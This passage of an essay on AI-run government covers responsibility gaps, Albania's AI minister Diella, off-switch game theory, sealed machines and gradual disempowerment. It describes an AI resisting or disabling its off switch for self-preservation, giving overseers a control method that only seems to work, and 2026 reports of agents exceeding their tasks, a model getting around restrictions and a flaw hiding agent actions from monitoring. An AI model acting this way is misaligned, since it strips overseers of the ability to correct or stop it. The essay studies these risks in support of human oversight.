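Chatbots have since given many people the kind of assistant Danaher described. They are useful for explaining a tax rule or helping to draft an appeal. But, as he expected, a few companies build most of them. A chatbot can also give a clear and plausible explanation of another program's decision without any information about how that program made it.

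### Who answers for the machine

Governments also have to answer for what they do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame a machine's manufacturer or operator because one of them could have predicted and controlled what it did. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, perhaps neither could. Matthias thought society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

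Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes little sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

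One reply is that the people who release an unpredictable machine are responsible for the risk they take. A man who lets a vicious dog run loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is still to blame when it bites someone. Similarly, a commander is responsible for using a weapon known to make mistakes, and its designers are responsible for testing it badly. The law can also make a company pay for the harm its products do even if nobody was careless. There may still be cases where everyone took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame, but this is also true of harm caused by bridges and medicines.

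This reply works well for a weapon that a commander can stop using, but less well for machine rule. People could blame the politicians who handed over power, but decades later those politicians might be dead, and nobody in office could explain or change the machine's latest decision.

### A machine that is always right

Suppose the machine never makes a mistake, even about moral questions, but no citizen can follow its reasons. It orders everyone to leave a valley so that engineers can flood it for a reservoir.

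For Arneson, the residents have a duty to leave if obeying such a machine has the best results overall, including the effects on people of living under orders they do not understand. A lifeguard in an emergency also gives some instructions without explaining them, but the sunbathers know what the lifeguard is trying to do and can see whether it is working, and the emergency will soon be over. The residents of the valley have none of these assurances.

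Danaher would say that the order lacks something legitimate decisions need, though good results might partly make up for this. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* criticises his argument as too simple and argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. If officials ordered the evacuation for secret reasons, residents could not find out whether someone had taken a bribe or ignored their interests. A machine that is always right has done neither, so it is harder to say what the residents have lost.

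In the example, however, the residents do not know that the machine is always right. They have only its record to go on, much like the citizens in Asimov's story about the Machines. On some questions a record could be enough. If the machine had predicted a hundred floods and all had come, people of every political outlook could accept its next warning without understanding it, just as patients take medicines whose workings nobody fully understands.

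But no later event will show whether a city's water supply was worth more than the valley's farms. People will judge the decision a success or a mistake depending on whether they care more about the city or the farms, so they will also disagree about the machine's record on such questions. Estlund's objection therefore still applies, even though the machine is infallible.

A nuclear decision involves both a question of fact and a question of value. A machine could in principle earn people's trust in judging whether missiles are really coming, although no state has a record of real attacks to test it against. But even a perfect record at detecting missiles would not give the machine the authority to decide whether to kill millions of people in return.

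### What people say they want

According to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, a quarter of Europeans in 2019 would have preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, as would about a third of people in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. Jackie Bischof (2019) reports that the Spanish university polled 2,500 adults. In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted politicians to curb automation and protect jobs, even if that slowed technological progress.

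An IE University survey asked Europeans about having fewer national MPs and giving the seats to an algorithm with access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests", according to María Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that 51 per cent supported the idea, as did over 60 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. IE University overstated this result in 2021 when it announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with algorithms.

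This wording probably raised the figure, because it combines AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which many voters would like anyway, and implies that the algorithm would serve them well. In the same survey, only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant to decide on their welfare payments or a visa to work abroad. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem more willing to replace politicians than the officials who handle their own cases.

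National differences were large. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports opposition of 69 per cent in Britain, 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the United States and China, or about 250 per country if the samples were the same size. Even with random samples, each national figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so opinion in Germany may have been evenly split. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used an AI system that could discuss politics with them.

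Majority support would not satisfy Estlund, since many of the people who said no are presumably reasonable. It could still matter, because if a parliament voted to give some seats to an algorithm, the algorithm's authority would come from that vote rather than from its competence.

### Diella, the Albanian minister

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system a place in government, at least in name. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, called Diella (Albanian for "sun"), as the minister in charge of public procurement. It had previously been a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama as saying that Diella "never sleeps" and has "no personal interests". The Cold War argument for tireless machines was the same, except that the human weakness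 to be avoided was panic rather than bribery.

Diella's legal position is less unusual than its title suggests. Tirana Times (2025) reports that Article 3 of the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for the AI minister, so a human politician answers for what it does. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and protested so loudly when Rama presented Diella to parliament that the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

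It is harder to establish what Diella decides. According to *Ράμα*, a Greek report from Reporter.gr, Rama said at first that Diella would award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of human oversight. The McGill article notes that Diella would not handle procurement alone. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated Albanian government notice from the Media and Information Agency, sets a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that its use there was still a plan. Nobody has published a record showing that Diella awards contracts better than officials do.

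The agency that built Diella soon faced a corruption case. In December 2025 investigators took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, over an alleged criminal network, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors suspect that the network rigged tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on when Diella completed its first year. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* adds that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case therefore does not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But even a program that cannot take bribes depends on people who might, which is why Danaher thought that rule by algorithm might turn into rule by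 the people behind it.

The actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her image and voice for Diella, and asked for €1 million in damages, according to DW. She named Rama, the agency and a private company among the defendants, but not Diella itself.

By about mid-November 2026 Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, and that it would not be closed off on Diella's screen, contrary to what people had heard at the beginning. He hoped the public would come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers", but only after losing bidders had gone through every page themselves.

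## Reversibility: whether power given to a machine can be taken back

Albania could remove Diella, its AI minister, with a new decree. The last premise of the argument for machine rule is that people could also reverse a mistaken handover of real power, or would never need to. Nobody can show that a machine is infallible, so a supporter of machine rule has to argue that people could take the power back.

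Being able to remove a bad machine can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. In an invented example, a country is considering letting a machine govern it for 50 years. There is a 90 per cent chance that the machine makes life better by 1 unit a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it makes life worse by 20 units a year. If the handover is permanent, the expected result is 50 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), a loss of 55 units. If people would recognise a bad machine after one year and could remove it, the expected result is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20, a gain of 43 units.

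A handover can become permanent if the builders seal the machine so that no enemy or weak leader can stop it, if the machine acts to keep its role, or if people lose the skills or institutions they would need to replace it.

### Sealed by design

Builders can have good reasons to seal a machine. A threat of automatic retaliation is binding only if the president can't call it off, and an enemy could disarm the country by capturing an off switch or frightening the person who holds it. Forbin sealed Colossus to keep enemies out, which also kept his own side from getting in.

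In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most extreme case, a power that nobody can remove. He uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It need not be oppressive, since a machine might enforce a few basic rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

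A singleton could solve problems that rival states cannot solve separately, such as arms races. In the earlier example of two peaceful states that attacked out of fear of each other, a power above them could have removed the reason to attack. But a singleton also puts all the eggs in one basket, as Bostrom puts it. If one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it and its neighbours can offer a better model. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might also prevent any challenge from within and last indefinitely.

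Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. That trend is fairly weak evidence, since many empires have also broken up. But no past empire could watch all its subjects at once, so those breakups don't show that a singleton would collapse too.

### The case for a machine nobody can stop

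Sealing a machine also protects it from human usurpers, who could otherwise seize its off switch and threaten to use it unless everyone else obeyed. Even if engineers learn to build AI that reliably does what its operators want, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* warns, that AI will give its operators immense power and could make states more stable and totalitarian than any before. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance might stop a small elite from using a technological lead against everyone else.

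Democracies already do something like this. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, because its drafters remembered how the Nazis had used legal powers to destroy the previous republic. But it allows the German people to replace it with a constitution they freely adopt, and it relies on human judges for enforcement.

Let b be the chance that the machine turns out to have bad goals, k the chance that people would notice and stop it in time if they had a switch, and u the chance that a usurper would gain control through that switch. If the two disasters are equally bad, and people never switch off a good machine by mistake, sealing the machine is safer only if

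u > b × k

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine has bad goals, and an even chance of stopping it in time if it does, the switch prevents harm 5 per cent of the time. Sealing the machine is therefore worthwhile only if the switch adds more than a 5 per cent chance of a takeover.

A supporter of sealing could reply that k is close to zero, because people could never tell that a machine much cleverer than themselves had gone wrong. But then people would also have found it hard to tell that the machine was good enough to seal, so they would have little reason to believe that b was small.

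Sealing the machine also doesn't stop someone who tampers with its goals before the builders seal it, and that person could then rule through it permanently. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties (hidden agendas that serve particular people) and requiring several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme action.

A state could apply the same idea to the off switch. Suppose five people hold keys and any three can stop the machine. If a usurper has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each keyholder, the chance of getting three or more is under 1 per cent. If each keyholder has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a machine that has gone wrong, at least three will recognise it 94 per cent of the time. The group is harder to corrupt than a single keyholder and more likely to recognise a fault. As with warning systems, this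 works only if the keyholders fail independently. If all five get their information from the machine, it could mislead them all at once.

### Good's proviso

An off switch is useful only if the machine does not prevent people from using it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", although he thought people would still feel greatly humbled.

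The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, was more hopeful about such machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition.

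Good's condition relies on a docile machine to tell people how to control it. A machine that wanted to stay in power could instead give them a method that only seemed to work. People might still benefit from the advice, because checking a method can be much easier than inventing it, just as a student can follow a proof that only a great mathematician could have found. But they would have to check the method without the machine's help and before giving the machine any power.

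Good (1959) wrote in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That is a sensible aim, but a machine with it may still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### The off-switch game

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because a machine that is off can't achieve anything. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine could therefore have a motive to resist being switched off even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself, contrary to what some people have argued. This doesn't show that any particular machine would act on that motive.

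Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, studied this motive with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch
- tell the human what it plans and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off
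- switch itself off

If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once. The human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, and both outcomes serve the robot's objective.

People do not always judge correctly, however. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, while being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, which is 8.5. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.5, because the human would prevent the bad outcome. If the human misjudges with probability e, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth

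0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below about 9.5 per cent. The next table varies the robot's confidence but keeps the same values for a good and a bad outcome.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the human misjudges less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
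| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A robot that is sure of itself and doubtful of people has no reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally, and they accept that deferring can be the wrong choice. For example, it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a big red off switch in a self-driving car taking the child to preschool alone.

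The earlier formula for a supervisor's veto gives the same thresholds, but here the machine does the calculation and may misjudge its own reliability. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident when 80 per cent would be justified, and the human misjudges 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting at once is better than deferring to the human, but acting is actually worth 4 and deferring is worth 6.8. Overconfidence therefore increases both the need for an off switch and the machine's incentive to disable it.

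Designers can try to make the machine less sure of what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful to its owner. They also found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Oversight may therefore get harder as the machine's decisions become more complex, and governing involves some of the most complex decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful.

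The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human to decide. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch first, then learn what it needed and make the decision itself. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried a different approach, making a machine indifferent to being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best makes the machine as willing to disable its off switch as to switch itself off.

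The off-switch game exposes a tension in the argument for machine rule. If human error is a reason to take decisions away from people, it also seems to be a reason not to let them switch off the machine. But if they can switch it off, the country still depends on their judgement.

The tension is only partial, because deciding whether to keep a ruler is easier than ruling. Passengers can tell that a ship has hit a rock without knowing how to navigate. People could also take weeks to review many of the machine's decisions before choosing whether to replace it, whereas a president has minutes to judge a missile warning. This helps only when the machine's mistakes are visible and leave time to act, which would not be the case if its first serious mistake were a nuclear launch.

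### Unable to manage without it

A machine can become permanent if people forget how to do its job, even if it has a working switch and would not resist being switched off. Suppose that a machine takes over from the officers who check missile warnings, the air force stops training replacements, and 8 per cent of the remaining officers leave each year. After 20 years fewer than one in five would be left, and they would be badly out of practice. The government could still switch the machine off, but even a machine worse than the original officers could by then be better than those who were left.

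This loss of skill can start before the handover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. This "anticipatory disinvestment" makes automation more likely, because fewer skilled people can compete with the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of whole societies without any sudden takeover or any plan by the machines. In their view, governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue, every state might become more like these oil states. Elections could continue, but governments would lose much less by ignoring voters.

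People have often had to take power back from rulers who would not give it up. They could do so because workers could strike, soldiers could refuse to fire and, as a last resort, the population could revolt. Automated security forces would not refuse to fire, and they might detect a protest before it started.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Some remedies move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and gives the money to people without work, for example, those people depend on the state for their income, but it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete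 and plausible plan.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it. People argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people may decide not to walk through. On this view, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI exists, so a smooth decline is unlikely.

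The history of the British monarchy supports both sides. The monarch still has to approve every law but last refused to do so in 1708, so a power can remain in law long after its holder stops daring to use it. But kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, not a quiet drift. Jedlička is probably right to expect conflict, but conflict would not necessarily restore human control. People have to resist while their strikes and refusals are still disruptive, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this leverage will shrink.

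Others doubt that the process could go far if AI systems faithfully served their users. Those users could ask their systems whether a policy would eventually make them lose control, and abandon it in time. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response, treats the paper as a useful account of how competition contributes to two other dangers, machines with the wrong goals and power in too few hands. It also accepts one of the paper's main claims, that cultures have had to keep people productive, and so alive, to survive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI replaced human labour.

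Honest advice would help, but it might not be enough. Each company's AI could correctly advise it to automate before its rivals did, even if all the companies would be better off waiting. They would need an enforceable agreement, which the advice would not provide, though it would make one easier to reach because all of them would see the danger.

### Pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AI systems can exceed their instructions and that developers can still stop work on them. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from that summer in which its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what people asked of them while searching federal websites. Hours after disclosing this in September, the company announced that it had paused training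 of its latest models. It had also halted development in July, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's September pause in training followed a separate incident in which a research model got around its restrictions. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after strengthening its security. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

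These incidents are evidence that a machine may not stay within the role people give it. They are weaker evidence that it would resist losing power, since exceeding a task is different from resisting shutdown. The pauses show that the people in charge could still stop, at least temporarily and during training.

But a pause in training is a fairly easy case. OpenAI lost time and presumably money, but no hospital or army relied on models still in training. A government that had let a machine run its missile defences for 20 years could not switch it off for a week without exposing itself to attack. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses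 affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
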